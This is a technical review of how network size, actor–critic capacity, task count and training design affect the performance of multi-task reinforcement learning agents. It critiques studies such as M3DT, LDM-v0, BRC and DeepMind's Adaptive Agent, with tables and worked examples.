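Kong, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Mastering Massive Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning via Mixture-of-Expert Decision Transformer*, found that larger decision transformers did better on control tasks up to about 20 million parameters, but that beyond this size there was no meaningful improvement for any number of tasks. Decision transformers had looked scalable on Atari. The study used a version that identifies its task from a short sample of recorded behaviour, and trained models of 1.5 million to 173 million parameters on 10 to 160 tasks. Scores fell as the number of tasks increased.

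| Tasks | Plain transformer, 1.5M | Plain transformer, 173M | With experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82.4 | 88.2 | 89.2 (48M) |
| 80 | 65.1 | 75.7 | 80.7 (98M) |
| 160 | 61.5 | 71.7 | 78.2 (174M) |

Enlarging the plain transformer raised its score by about 6 points on 10 tasks and about 10 points on 80 or 160. The bigger gains on the larger suites don't necessarily show that more tasks require more capacity, because scores there also had more room to improve. The larger network closed 33% of the smaller one's gap to a perfect score on 10 tasks, 30% on 80 and 26% on 160, so by that measure size helped slightly less as the number of tasks grew.

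Half of the 160 tasks are also variations on just two, in which a simulated cheetah runs at one of 40 speeds or a simulated ant walks in one of 40 directions. With all 160 tasks in training, the small transformer scored 87 on this half and the large one 90. On the other half, drawn from Meta-World and DeepMind Control, the small one scored 35 and the large one 53. The overall average therefore understates the effect of size on the harder tasks, which is fairly large. However, Kong and colleagues checked the two halves separately and report that growth in the score on the harder half stalled in the same way.

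They suspected gradient conflict, in which tasks pull shared weights in opposing directions. Their remedy, M3DT, gives groups of tasks their own weights, in three stages:

1. A small transformer with 5 million parameters trains on all the tasks, and stops when gradient conflict peaks.
2. The tasks are split into groups, and each group trains its own "expert", a set of extra layers, while the shared network stays frozen.
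3. A router learns how to weight the experts' outputs, while everything else stays frozen.

With 40 experts, M3DT has about as many parameters as the large plain transformer, but it scores 78.2 on 160 tasks while the transformer scores 71.7. The added parameters alone do not explain the gain, which seems to come from giving each set of weights fewer tasks to learn. When Kong and colleagues trained the same architecture all at once, it scored 71.9, and when they trained every expert on all the tasks, it scored 67.3. Grouping tasks at random worked nearly as well as grouping them by similarity.

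M3DT also used much more computation, which complicates the comparison. Kong and colleagues report about 24 hours of training for M3DT and 21 for the large plain transformer, but they count the second stage as the 1.8 hours that one expert takes, because the experts can train in parallel. Training all forty experts would take 72 GPU hours, which brings the total for the three stages to about 94, more than four times the plain transformer's. Nobody has tested whether a plain transformer would also improve with four times the training.

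Adding experts also stopped helping, at around 40 on the full suite. This was partly because good weights became harder for the router to produce as the number of experts grew. When Kong and colleagues picked the right expert for each task by hand, performance kept rising up to a larger number of experts.

### LDM-v0

The sweep of model sizes with the most tasks appears in *Towards Scalable Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with Large Decision Models* (Kulak, June 2026). Kulak trained a transformer called LDM-v0 on about 3,000 environments, including robot control, trading simulations and video games. The model learns purely by imitation, predicting an expert's next action from the recent history of observations, actions and rewards.

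To create the experts, Kulak trained up to three standard reinforcement learning agents per environment. An automated filter removed any that had not clearly improved or that fell below 95% of the best agent's performance, leaving about 4,000. Each agent's final policy then labelled all the observations from its own training with the action it would now take. LDM-v0 therefore trains on situations an agent meets early in its training, paired with the actions the fully trained agent would take. The resulting dataset has 9.3 billion transitions, with much better actions than the weak Atari recordings.

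Kulak tested models with 32, 70, 308 and 736 million parameters and measured the share of environments in which each model reached at least 80% of the expert's performance. On this scale, 0% is the expert's average return in the first tenth of its training, and 100% is its average in the last tenth. The share rose substantially up to 308 million parameters and then levelled off. The 308-million model passed the 80% mark in just over 1,600 environments, a little more than half, so the share could still have risen much further.

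However, because of memory limits, the largest model trained with batches of 384, while the others used 1,024. Kulak plots performance against the number of transitions processed, so at any point on the plot the largest model has made 2.7 times as many updates as the others, each from a noisier estimate of the gradient. The extra updates could improve performance, but the noise could reduce it, so the plateau may reflect the model's size, its batch size or both. Training the 308-million-parameter model with batches of 384 would help separate these effects. So would training the largest model with an effective batch size of 1,024, which is possible without more memory by accumulating gradients over several small batches.

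Kulak captions the plot a "model size scaling law" but does not fit an equation, and says that more experiments are needed to describe the scaling precisely. The results so far support the claim that imitation across thousands of environments benefits from models with well over 32 million parameters.

A future fit would also have to account for the 80% threshold, since a larger model's improvement from 20% to 79% on an environment doesn't count. With 3,000 independent environments, such effects would largely average out. But ten software libraries supply nearly two thirds of the environments, and Kulak notes that some libraries contain many closely related tasks. If a group of related tasks crosses the threshold at once, the curve could jump in a way that one would not have predicted from smaller models.

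### Comparing offline and online sweeps

In both offline and online sweeps, the design of the network and its loss can determine whether size helps at all. BRC found that a plain critic got worse as it grew, while a normalised critic with a classification loss improved. Kumar and colleagues found much the same on Atari, with different networks and no exploration. Poor exploration is therefore less likely to be the only reason larger networks fail online. Some fail even with plenty of good data, which suggests a problem with the training itself.

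The studies disagree more about where the gains stop. Kong and colleagues saw little improvement beyond 20 million parameters, and TD-MPC2 gained only 2.6 points between 48 million and 317 million. BRC, which was trained online, was still improving beyond 250 million parameters with only nine tasks. Task difficulty may explain part of the disagreement. *Out-of-Distribution Generalisation with Sequence Models in Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that performance saturates at smaller sizes on easier tasks, and BRC's nine humanoid tasks are probably harder than running at 40 slightly different speeds.

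The disagreement on the 80 tasks that TD-MPC2 and BRC share may come from what the researchers measured. The TD-MPC2 sweep compares final scores, while the BRC sweep counts the steps needed to reach a fixed score, and that number can keep falling as models grow even after final scores have levelled off. Lee and colleagues also found that larger decision transformers reached higher scores after the same amount of training.

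An online agent can also improve its own data, whereas offline recordings stay the same however capable the network becomes. A larger network that learns a better policy online will reach states that a smaller one never saw, and can then learn from them. Gains from size could therefore last longer online. They could also end sooner if a large network explores poorly early on and never finds the rewards that its extra capacity would have helped it exploit.

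Researchers should test a curve fitted to offline results directly before using it to forecast an online agent's score. One way would be to save the replay buffer of a single online multi-task agent, train networks of every size on it offline, and compare their scores with those of the same networks trained online. The gap between the two curves would show how much of the online effect of size comes from the data each network collects.

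## Experiments that enlarge or remove one part of the agent

McLean and colleagues widened the actor and critic together, so either network could have been responsible for the gains. Researchers can separate their effects by resizing or removing only one part of an agent.

### Shrinking the actor or the critic

McLean and colleagues started with an MT10 agent whose actor and critic were both 1024 units wide, then narrowed one network at a time to 400 or 200. The agent did about as well as the original when only the actor was narrowed, even to 200, but much worse when only the critic was. They plot ten runs per configuration and call the drop "substantial" without giving a number, so the direction of the difference is clearer than its size.

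Narrowing the actor from a width of 1024 to 200 cut its hidden weights by 96%, from about 2.1 million to 80,000, with no visible loss of performance. The comparison slightly disadvantages the critic, because soft actor-critic normally trains two critics. Narrowing both to 400 removes about 3.6 million hidden weights, whereas narrowing the actor to 200 removes 2.0 million.

The test covers one suite and one reference width, and it only shrinks networks. It suggests that a critic of width 400 is too small for MT10, but not that a critic wider than 1024 would help. An actor might also need more capacity on HumanoidBench, where it outputs 19 or 61 numbers instead of 4.

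Other studies have enlarged only the actor, generally in agents that learn a single task. *Scalable Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Policies via Adjoint Matching* (2026) enlarged the actor from 290,000 to 106 million parameters on a set of humanoid tasks and found no large improvement. In *RN-D* (2026), wider actors learned faster, but the widest sometimes finished slightly below narrower ones. *SimBa* (2024) varied the size of both networks on hard DeepMind Control tasks and found that enlarging the critic generally helped, while enlarging the actor tended to lower the score.

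In *Optimistic critics can empower small actors*, Mastikhina, Sreenivas and Castro (2025) found that shrinking the actor lowered returns in every environment they show. They trained soft actor-critic on single DeepMind Control tasks and cut the actor's two hidden layers from 256 units each to 128, 32 or 8. The main cause seems to be that small actors collect worse data, since a full-sized actor also did badly when trained on a small actor's experience. The critics also contributed. Soft actor-critic uses the lower of its two critics' estimates, and switching to the average or the higher estimate often recovered much of the lost return.

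This result does not necessarily conflict with the MT10 test, which probably never included an actor small enough to hurt performance. The narrowest MT10 actor has three hidden layers and 80,000 hidden weights, more than the roughly 66,000 in the full-sized actor that Mastikhina and colleagues started from.

### Many value functions in one critic

McLean and colleagues suggest that the critic needs more capacity because it has to fit a value function for every task. This is plausible, but the actor also has to learn a behaviour for every task, so the explanation holds only if tasks differ more in their values than in the actions they require.

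It also can't be the whole explanation, because the same asymmetry appears in agents that learn one task. Nauman, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2024) trained over 15,000 agents while developing BRO, the predecessor of BRC. Their paper, *Bigger, Regularized, Optimistic*, reports that enlarging the critic helped far more than enlarging the actor, which sometimes hurt performance. McLean and colleagues note the similarity and suggest that the asymmetry may be a basic property of actor-critic methods.

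One could test the explanation by repeating the swap with 1, 10 and 50 tasks and scoring every agent on the tasks they share. If fitting many value functions uses up the critic's capacity, a narrow critic should reduce scores more as tasks are added. Another test would replace the shared critic with a small critic for each task, so that none has to fit more than one task, while keeping the total number of weights the same.

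Liu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics*, ran experiments close to the second test, but with variants of one task instead of different tasks. Their agent controlled a two-legged walker and trained on 100 terrains. When the shared critic had no input identifying the terrain, the agent's average return on unseen terrains was 90.7. Making that critic about five times larger did not get the agent past its plateau. Giving the critic the terrain's index raised the return to 155.6 or 190.4, depending on how the index entered the network.

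If two environments give the critic the same input but lead to different returns, even a larger critic can at best predict an average. Suppose the best action returns 1 in an easy environment and 0.2 in a hard one, and the two environments are equally common. Once the actor mostly picks the best action, the critic's estimate settles near 0.6. Training then encourages a worse action that returns 0.9 in the easy environment, because 0.9 is above the estimate, and discourages the best action in the hard environment, because 0.2 is below it.

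Multi-task critics usually receive a task label, so they avoid this problem, but the experiment shows that a critic can fail to fit several value functions for reasons unrelated to its size. Liu and colleagues also tried a separate critic for each terrain, which learned much more slowly than critics that shared most of their weights. They point out that two environments with very different values can cause more difficulty than many environments with similar values. The same probably applies to tasks, in which case K alone would be a poor guide to how large a critic needs to be.

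### Dividing the credit for BRC

*Bigger, Regularized, Categorical* also puts a number on the critic's contribution. The researchers considered three changes to a simpler agent:

- a critic 4096 units wide instead of 512, or about 256 million parameters instead of 4 million
- a classification loss with rescaled rewards, instead of a squared error without rescaling
- a learned vector to identify each task, called a task embedding, instead of a separate output head per task

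The researchers trained agents with all eight combinations of the changes on the nine HumanoidBench locomotion tasks. Removing any of the changes from the full agent lowered its score. Using the Shapley value to divide the credit, they attributed 62% of the improvement to the larger critic.

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a payoff among players who earned it together. Here the players are components of an agent. One adds the components in some order, notes how much the score rises when each goes in, and then averages over all possible orders. For a component i, this is

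φ_i = (1/n!) Σ [v(P ∪ {i}) − v(P)]

where n is the number of components, v is the score of an agent with a given set of components, P is the set already present when i goes in, and the sum runs over all n! orders.

In an invented example, the basic agent scores 30 out of 100. It scores 42 with only the larger critic, 36 with only the new loss and 33 with only the embeddings. It scores 66 with the critic and loss, 48 with the critic and embeddings, 39 with the loss and embeddings, and 75 with all three. The table shows how much each component adds in each of the six orders in which the three can be added.

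| Order | Critic | Loss | Embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic, loss, embeddings | 12 | 24 | 9 |
| Critic, embeddings, loss | 12 | 27 | 6 |
| Loss, critic, embeddings | 30 | 6 | 9 |
| Loss, embeddings, critic | 36 | 6 | 3 |
| Embeddings, critic, loss | 15 | 27 | 3 |
| Embeddings, loss, critic | 36 | 6 | 3 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 23.5 | 16 | 5.5 |

The averages, or Shapley values, add up to 45 points, the full gain from 30 to 75, and the critic's share is 52%. But the larger critic adds only 12 points to the basic agent and 36 to an agent that already has the other two components. The 36-point gain is the right figure for forecasting the effect of a bigger critic in the finished agent, because the Shapley value also includes results from agents that nobody plans to scale up.

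The 62% also depends on which sizes the researchers compared. Going from 512 to 4096 units multiplies the parameter count by 64, and a smaller increase would probably have lowered the percentage attributed to the critic. Both versions of the critic seem to have the same normalised residual design, so the 62% excludes the benefit of that design over a plain critic.

In BRO, by contrast, a larger critic partly replaced several refinements to the algorithm, such as more optimistic exploration. Nauman and colleagues found that these refinements helped agents with critics of about 1 million and 5 million parameters, but not those with 26 million. Researchers therefore have to measure, for each component, whether adding it makes size more or less valuable.

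### Losses and labels when rewards differ

A squared-error loss lets tasks with high rewards dominate the training of a shared critic. Suppose the critic's estimates are 10% too low on two tasks whose correct values are 10 and 1000, so the errors are 1 and 100. The gradient of a squared error with respect to the critic's output is proportional to the error, so the second task's gradient is 100 times as large.

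BRC's critic instead outputs probabilities over 101 bins evenly spaced from −10 to 10. The gradient at the output for each bin is the predicted probability minus the target probability, so it stays between −1 and 1 however large a task's rewards are.

The bins only work if values stay within their range, so BRC divides each task's rewards by roughly the largest return the agent has seen on that task so far, then multiplies them by 10. This rescaling would also help with a squared error, so the BRC paper compares three versions: squared error alone, squared error with rescaling, and classification with rescaling. Rescaling alone partly reduced the imbalance between tasks, and adding classification reduced it further. In the test of all eight combinations, however, rescaling and classification were always used together, so that test shows only their combined effect.

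The choice of task label also changed how critic size affected the results. Embeddings beat separate output heads at every size tested. With separate heads, the multi-task agent overtook single-task agents only once its critic was large enough. Researchers who tested only small critics with separate heads would therefore have concluded that sharing a network across tasks hurts performance, though they could have concluded the opposite had they used embeddings.

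### Gradient conflict in larger critics

Two tasks' gradients conflict when the angle between them exceeds 90 degrees. *Bigger, Regularized, Categorical* reports that the share of conflicting gradients fell as the critic grew. The researchers suggest that large enough critics may not need "gradient surgery", a technique that edits conflicting gradients before each update.

Adding weights to a network does not by itself reduce conflicts by this measure, because two random gradients have a negative dot product about half the time at any network size. The decline therefore suggests that something about the learning changed. But the measure counts gradients that barely conflict the same as gradients that point in opposite directions, so it doesn't measure how much damage the remaining conflicts did.

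The rate of gradient conflict also fell in single-task agents. Larger critics may produce more consistent gradients in general, in which case the decline is weak evidence of reduced interference between tasks. The score rose as conflicts became rarer, but greater size could have caused both changes. Applying gradient surgery to critics of several sizes could test whether conflict limits the performance of small critics. If it does, surgery should improve their scores the most.

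Kong and colleagues suspected that gradient conflict was why their offline decision transformers stopped improving with size. The two findings are compatible, since these transformers learned by imitation on up to 160 tasks and had no critic. Still, it is risky to assume that enlarging a multi-task network will always resolve its gradient conflicts.

### Removing the encoder

Obando-Ceron and colleagues removed MR.Q's encoder to test how much it matters. The actor and critics received the raw state and the 512-number instruction vector directly. MR.Q scored higher than this simpler agent in three of four groups of MMBench tasks and about the same in the fourth. The simpler agent still matched or beat Newt in all four, so a fairly good multi-task agent does not need the encoder.

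The team also counted how many independent directions, or principal components, account for 95% of the variance in each agent's features. Removing the encoder reduced the number from 89 to 21 on a suite of 12 DeepMind Control tasks, and from 66 to 15 on six tasks from the MuJoCo suite. More of the critic's units also became dormant, or almost inactive, and its value loss was higher. The team concludes that predictive training gives the critic richer features and lets it use more of its capacity.

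Part of the drop may come simply from comparing different kinds of input, which seem to be MR.Q's encoded state and the simpler agent's raw input. The instruction vector is constant within each task, so 12 tasks can add at most 11 directions of variation, and six tasks at most five. Any others would have to come from the raw states. Such an input would have few directions even if nothing had gone wrong in training. The dormant units and higher loss are better evidence of a problem in the critic, though they don't show how much either one lowered the score.

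Removing the encoder removes layers and parameters as well as the predictive training. A cleaner experiment would keep the encoder and switch off its prediction losses, so that both agents had the same size and architecture.

The team's PPO experiment, in which predictive training raised the score at all four network sizes, comes closer to testing whether better representations make size more useful. Each agent learned only one simulated running task, HalfCheetah or Humanoid, so interference between tasks cannot explain why ordinary PPO failed to benefit from size. But showing that predictive training helps agents use the extra capacity of larger networks would require its advantage over ordinary PPO to grow with network size. Obando-Ceron and colleagues report a consistent advantage and less sensitivity to size, which would also fit a constant advantage.

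### Equal totals, different agents

These experiments show that performance depends on how an agent's parameters are divided between actor and critics, which can't be determined from N alone. For example, two MT10 agents could each have one actor and two critics, all with three hidden layers, and about 2.7 million hidden weights in total. The first could have an actor 1024 units wide and critics 400 units wide, and the second an actor 400 units wide and critics 777 units wide. McLean and colleagues found that the first combination did much worse than an agent with wide critics, so the second would probably score higher.

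A law that depends only on total N can therefore fail when the parameters are divided differently. For example, a law fitted to a sweep that widens every network together might predict a sizeable gain from doubling N, but the swap test suggests that the gain could be close to zero if a researcher doubles N by enlarging only the actor.

Counting the actor's and critic's parameters separately would fix this problem, but others would remain. Switching BRC's critic from squared error to classification adds about 400,000 output weights to each critic, well under 1% of its parameters, yet it affects how the score changes with network size. Predictive training can likewise change what an encoder learns without changing the size of the actor or critics. Two agents with equal N can therefore follow different curves, and a law fitted to one may not hold for the other.

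## Experiments that vary the number of tasks and the network size together

A scaling law fitted on MT10 would be much more useful if it also held on MT50. That depends on whether the benefit of a larger network changes with the number of tasks, K. A size sweep on a single suite can't show this, and comparing sweeps from different studies doesn't help much because their robots, critics and training budgets also differ. Testing it requires a crossed design, in which researchers train every network size on every number of tasks and change nothing else.

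### How to read a crossed design

The smallest crossed design has two network sizes and two numbers of tasks. The success rates below are invented, and each is an average over the same ten tasks.

| Network | Trained on 10 tasks | Trained on 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Wide | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Gain from width | 0.06 | 0.15 |

Extra tasks hurt the narrow network and help the wide one, so a researcher who tried only one width would draw a conclusion that doesn't hold for the other. The difference between the two gains, 0.09, is the interaction between size and task count. If the interaction were zero at every size, adding tasks would shift the whole size curve up or down by a constant, and a few runs on a new suite would be enough to find its position. With an interaction, at least one of the constants a and b in the saturating power law depends on K.

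Researchers also need to score the agents on the same tasks. An average over MT50 includes 40 tasks that an MT10 agent is not trained on, and a larger network might help more on those tasks simply because they are harder.

Estimates of an interaction are imprecise because they combine the noise in all four averages. If each average has a standard error of e, the standard error is about 1.4e for the gain from width and 2e for the interaction. With three runs per cell and a standard deviation of 0.05 between runs, the interaction's standard error would be 0.058, so an estimate of 0.09 could easily be due to chance. Ten runs per cell would reduce the standard error to 0.032.

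### Plasticity loss and dormant neurons

McLean and colleagues varied network width on each of three Meta-World suites, with 10, 25 and 50 tasks, but they compared the suites by how many neurons were dormant. They used dormancy as a sign of plasticity loss, which is a network's declining ability to learn from new data as training goes on.

The dormant-neuron score comes from Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. For unit i in a layer of H units, it is

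s_i = E|h_i(x)| / [ (1/H) Σ_k E|h_k(x)| ]

where h_i(x) is the unit's activation on input x, E is an average over inputs, and the sum runs over all units in the layer. A unit is dormant if its score is at or below a threshold τ. Suppose the four units of a small layer have mean absolute activations of 4, 3, 0.96 and 0.04. The layer's average is 2, so the scores are 2, 1.5, 0.48 and 0.02. With τ at 0.1, only the last unit is dormant, or 25% of the layer. With τ at 0, none is, because even the last unit sometimes activates.

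Shifting targets seem to be the main cause of dormancy. When Sokar and colleagues trained an image classifier, the number of dormant neurons fell over time while the labels stayed fixed, but jumped each time they shuffled the labels. Dormancy also increased in agents that learned from fixed recordings, where the bootstrapped targets still move, and decreased when the team replaced those targets with fixed random ones. More updates per environment step led to more dormant neurons.

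### Ten, 25 and 50 Meta-World tasks

McLean and colleagues built their 25-task suite from the ten tasks of MT10 and 15 others from MT50, choosing a mix of solved and unsolved tasks. Across the three suites, large networks had far fewer dormant neurons when they trained on many tasks. The share of dormant neurons grew with width on MT10, while networks trained on MT50 showed almost no sign of plasticity loss, even at width 4096.

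Their explanation is that a wide network can learn ten tasks with only some of its neurons, while fifty tasks use more of them. They recommend increasing the number of tasks along with network size.

Success on MT10 still rose with width, despite the dormant neurons. These findings are compatible because a wider network can have a larger share of dormant neurons and still have more active ones. For example, if half the units in a layer of width 4096 were dormant, the remaining 2048 would still be twice the total in a layer of width 1024.

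The main problem with the comparison is that more tasks also meant more data. Each task added two million training steps, so the total rose from 20 million on MT10 to 100 million on MT50. The replay buffer held 100,000 transitions per task, so it grew from one million to five million. A wide network may stay active because it has more varied experience to fit, regardless of the number of tasks. Training on MT10 for 100 million steps would be one way to test this.

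The ratio of updates to data may have changed too. If the agent makes one update after every round of one step per task, an MT50 agent makes a fifth as many updates per environment step as an MT10 agent. Sokar and colleagues found that more frequent updates increase dormancy, so the lower ratio alone could reduce it.

Difficulty is another possible explanation. A good MT10 agent has solved most of its tasks, whereas an MT50 agent still has many left to learn, so the number of unsolved tasks could matter more than the total. McLean and colleagues also suggest that variation within tasks may contribute, since each Meta-World task has up to 50 arrangements of objects and goals, for a total of up to 500 on MT10 and 2,500 on MT50.

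### Whether dormancy predicts returns

The evidence that dormancy reliably predicts returns is mixed. If it does, these results are good evidence that increasing network size helps more when there are more tasks.

Sokar and colleagues found evidence that dormant neurons harm learning. Periodically resetting these neurons improved scores on Atari, especially for agents that made many updates per step. When they trained two networks to imitate a stronger agent, the one that started with many dormant neurons did worse than the freshly initialised one. But deleting dormant neurons during training did not change an agent's performance. Any harm therefore seems to come from the network being less able to learn later, and an MT10 agent never has to learn a new task.

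*Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey, says it is unclear whether dormant neurons cause plasticity loss or merely accompany it. In *Overestimation, Overfitting, and Plasticity in Actor-Critic* (2024), Nauman, Bortkiewicz and colleagues compared over 60 versions of soft actor-critic on 14 single tasks. Measures of plasticity loss correlated with poor performance overall, but the relationship varied considerably between tasks.

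Todorov, Cardenas-Cartagena and colleagues (2025) provide the most relevant evidence in *Sparsity-Driven Plasticity in Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*. They trained multi-task agents on small grid worlds and modified three kinds of network: a shared one with a separate head for each task, a standard mixture of experts, and MOORE, which McLean and colleagues also tested. The table gives some of the interquartile mean scores for the shared network and MOORE on a suite of five tasks, where 1 is the highest possible reward.

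| Network | Modification | Dormant neurons | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | none | – | 0.65 |
| Shared | gradually removing the smallest weights | fewer | 0.81 |
| Shared | layer normalisation | very few | 0.33 |
| MOORE | none | – | 0.84 |
| MOORE | sparse connections, regularly rewired | fewer | 0.78 |

Every modification in the table reduced dormancy, but only one improved the score. Layer normalisation halved the score, apparently because the network's features became much less varied even though nearly all its neurons were active. A low dormancy count is therefore not a reliable sign of a good agent. Normalisation isn't harmful to multi-task agents in general, since BRC's critic relies on it.

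Todorov and colleagues also tried pruning on MT10, where the results better supported dormancy as a predictor. Pruning only the actor reduced its dormant neurons and raised the success rate from 73% (95% interval 67–75%) to 81% (77–83%). The improvement may have come from the lower dormancy or from another effect of pruning. Either way, the actor did better with fewer non-zero weights, which is hard to reconcile with a law based on parameter count.

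The relationship between network size and dormancy also varies. Mastikhina and colleagues found that in single-task agents, smaller actors tended to have more dormant neurons, the opposite of the trend on MT10. *Network Sparsity Unlocks the Scaling Potential of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that dormancy rises in the critics of large dense networks but not in those of large sparse ones.

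The score may also be a poor measure for critics like BRC's. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Measure gradients, not activations! Enhancing neuronal activity in deep reinforcement learning*, tested it on BroNet, the residual design that BRC uses. Resetting the neurons it identified as dormant did not restore the agent's ability to learn, and many of them were still receiving strong gradients. They argue that skip connections and normalisation change activations in ways that hide how much a neuron can still learn, so they replace the activation in the formula with the size of the gradient reaching the neuron. *Stagnant Neuron* (2026) also found a different measure more useful than dormancy, in systems where several agents learn together.

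The Meta-World results are therefore weak evidence about how the number of tasks affects the benefit of network size. McLean and colleagues could provide stronger evidence by reporting success at every network width on the ten tasks that all three suites share.

### Three, six and nine humanoid tasks

*Bigger, Regularized, Categorical* contains a crossed experiment that does compare scores on shared tasks. The researchers trained BRC at several critic sizes on three nested sets of HumanoidBench tasks:

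- three tasks: walking, climbing stairs and sliding
- six tasks: the same three plus standing, crawling and moving between poles
- nine tasks: the same six plus running, hurdles and a maze

The researchers scored every agent on walking, stairs and sliding. Performance on these three tasks improved as they added other tasks, most clearly with the largest critics. This is the most direct evidence that the benefit of network size depends on the number of tasks, at least for this agent and this robot.

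Extra training on the three shared tasks can't explain the improvement, because every agent took a million steps on each task. If anything, adding tasks reduced the training on each one, because BRC makes about the same number of updates however many tasks it is learning. Assuming equal batch sizes and an even split between tasks, the nine-task agent trained on a third as many samples from the walking task as the three-task agent.

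Total experience with the robot also grew, from three million steps to nine million, so the extra data may explain part of the improvement. Giving the three-task agent three million steps per task would match the totals but also give that agent more practice on the scored tasks.

The evidence for the interaction is also somewhat imprecise, because the researchers used only three to five runs per configuration and plotted the results without estimating the interaction or its uncertainty. They added tasks in only one order. Running and hurdles probably have more in common with walking than crawling does, so the step from six tasks to nine may add more relevant experience than the step from three to six.

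The second half of the experiment tested the agents on running, hurdles and the maze. The nine-task agent had already trained on these, so the researchers used only the three-task and six-task agents. They copied each agent's weights into a new single-task agent and trained it on one of the new tasks. Final performance improved with both the size of the critic and the number of earlier tasks.

A related experiment compared two agents on 15 new tasks from Meta-World and HumanoidBench. One started with the trained weights, and the other started with untrained weights and the old replay buffer. Both had access to the same earlier experience, but the agent with the trained weights learned faster and reached higher returns. This suggests that the benefit of earlier training doesn't come just from having more data.

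When tasks are similar, transfer can take very little data. After learning to manipulate 85 objects with a simulated hand, BRC succeeded over 90% of the time on 29 new objects with its network unchanged. It needed only 300 transitions to choose the best of its existing task embeddings. Counting the objects as 85 tasks probably overstates how varied the agent's learning had to be. With different robot bodies, training on several tasks helped in some cases but not in others.

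### EZ-M at one size

Liu and colleagues varied the number of tasks but not the network size when they tested EZ-M, the agent that plans with a world model. They trained its 16-million-parameter network on one, four or nine HumanoidBench tasks, with three runs per setting. For the four-task setting, they split eight tasks into two groups. The nine-task agent also trained on the maze, but the average score covers only the other eight tasks. That score rose with the number of tasks, which they call a "positive scaling law".

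The experiment has three settings and no fitted equation, so it doesn't provide a scaling law that can forecast results. It also uses only one network size, so it can't show an interaction between network size and the number of tasks. It does suggest that 16 million parameters are enough for nine of these tasks. One shared network did better on average than the eight single-task agents, even though they have 128 million parameters in total.

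They report that the comparison uses "the same total environment step budget", which is ambiguous. They more likely gave each task the same number of steps in every setting, because their learning curves plot each task against up to a million steps. The nine-task network would then have trained on nine times as much experience as each single-task network, which is the same confound as in the other two studies. If the nine-task agent instead had the same total as one single-task agent, it would have had only a ninth as many steps for each task, and the result would be remarkable.

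### A theorem about the cost per task

Liu and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why adding tasks should help an agent with a world model. Let d_dyn be the amount of experience needed to learn the dynamics, or how the robot's body responds to actions, and d_rew the amount needed to learn one task's reward function. They assume that an agent without a world model learns each task from scratch, and that an agent with one learns the dynamics only once:

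without a model: K (d_dyn + d_rew)

with a model: d_dyn + K d_rew

Dividing by K gives the training needed per task. As K grows, this approaches d_rew with a model but stays at d_dyn + d_rew without one. For example, suppose the dynamics take 900,000 steps to learn and each reward function takes 100,000. One task then takes a million steps either way. With nine tasks, each task takes an average of 200,000 steps with a model and still takes a million without one.

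The algebra is simple, so the conclusion depends almost entirely on the assumptions. The least convincing assumption is that agents without a world model face what Liu and colleagues call "worst-case interference", in which tasks need different actions in the same state and their gradients conflict so badly that the agent shares nothing useful between them. But a multi-task agent also receives a task label, so it can learn to act differently in the same state for each task. BRC has no world model, and Liu and colleagues' own table shows that it benefits from training on several tasks together. The returns below are from after a million steps.

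| Task | BRC trained on one task | BRC trained on nine tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Run | 439 | 772 |
| Stairs | 322 | 475 |
| Slide | 578 | 832 |
| Hurdles | 100 | 232 |

On the other five tasks, the two versions differ by at most 28 points. Of the 14 tasks with hands attached, the multi-task version of BRC has the higher return on 11, although some differences are tiny. An agent that learned every task from scratch would not show this pattern.

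Liu and colleagues find that gradients from the walking and running tasks are more similar in EZ-M than in BRC. This supports the idea that a world model makes sharing easier, but it doesn't show that sharing is impossible without one.

It is more reasonable to assume that tasks share one set of dynamics when they all use the same body, and the paper acknowledges that the benefit may shrink with different bodies. Even with one body, stairs and hurdles change what happens when the robot moves its leg forward. Liu and colleagues found that the task label was especially important as an input to the dynamics and reward networks. If the dynamics were identical across tasks, the dynamics network would not need the label.

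The theorem also covers only the experience needed to learn dynamics and rewards. EZ-M has to learn a policy and a value function as well, and gradients from different tasks can still conflict in learning these because the tasks share weights. It also has to explore, since a model trained on walking may be inaccurate for a robot on its hands and knees.

The theorem doesn't include parameter count. Its proof assumes that one set of weights can predict the dynamics of every task as well as possible, which may be false for a small network. More varied tasks might therefore require a larger world model, but the theorem doesn't provide a way to calculate how much larger.

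### DeepMind's Adaptive Agent

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), by DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team, describes an earlier crossed experiment that kept the total amount of experience fixed. The agent acts in XLand, a simulated 3D world in which each task combines a physical layout with a "game", which consists of a goal and rules about how objects react when they meet. Some rules may be hidden, so the agent has to experiment. It gets several attempts at each task and remembers the earlier ones, but its weights don't change during the test.

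The team trained Transformers with 23 million and 75 million parameters, or 76 million and 175 million including the rest of the agent. Each size trained on two pools of tasks:

| Pool | Layouts | Games | Possible combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 4,000 | 50,000 | 200 million |
| Large | 50,000 | 500,000 | 25 billion |

All four agents trained for 25 billion steps and were tested on the same 1,000 new tasks. Both network sizes scored higher after training on the large task pool, and the larger network gained more. The team suggests that large networks are especially prone to overfitting a small pool.

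An agent trains on only a fraction of even the small pool of 200 million tasks. Each selected task supplied 30 episodes, with one to six attempts per episode and 75 to 300 steps per attempt, or about 20,000 steps per task at average lengths. At that rate, 25 billion steps would cover a little over a million tasks from either pool, so the two agents of each size saw roughly the same number of tasks. The main difference was how often they saw the same layout. An average layout would appear in about 300 of those tasks with the small pool and about 25 with the large one.

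This is good evidence that task variety can make a larger network more valuable even when the total amount of data is fixed. However, the team trained each configuration only once, citing low variation between runs. They also plotted scores on a scale that stretches differences near the maximum, so a rise from 0.90 to 0.95 looks as large as one from 0.50 to 0.75. Since the larger network starts from a higher score, its advantage may look smaller on an ordinary scale.

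A second experiment found that larger networks could do worse when the tasks lacked variety. The team replaced the varied layouts with a single empty room, but added 5,000 starting arrangements of objects to keep the number of tasks about the same. Scores in the empty room fell once the Transformer grew beyond 42 million parameters, while scores with varied layouts kept rising. However, the two sets of agents began by imitating different teachers and took different tests, so the layouts may not be the only reason for the difference.

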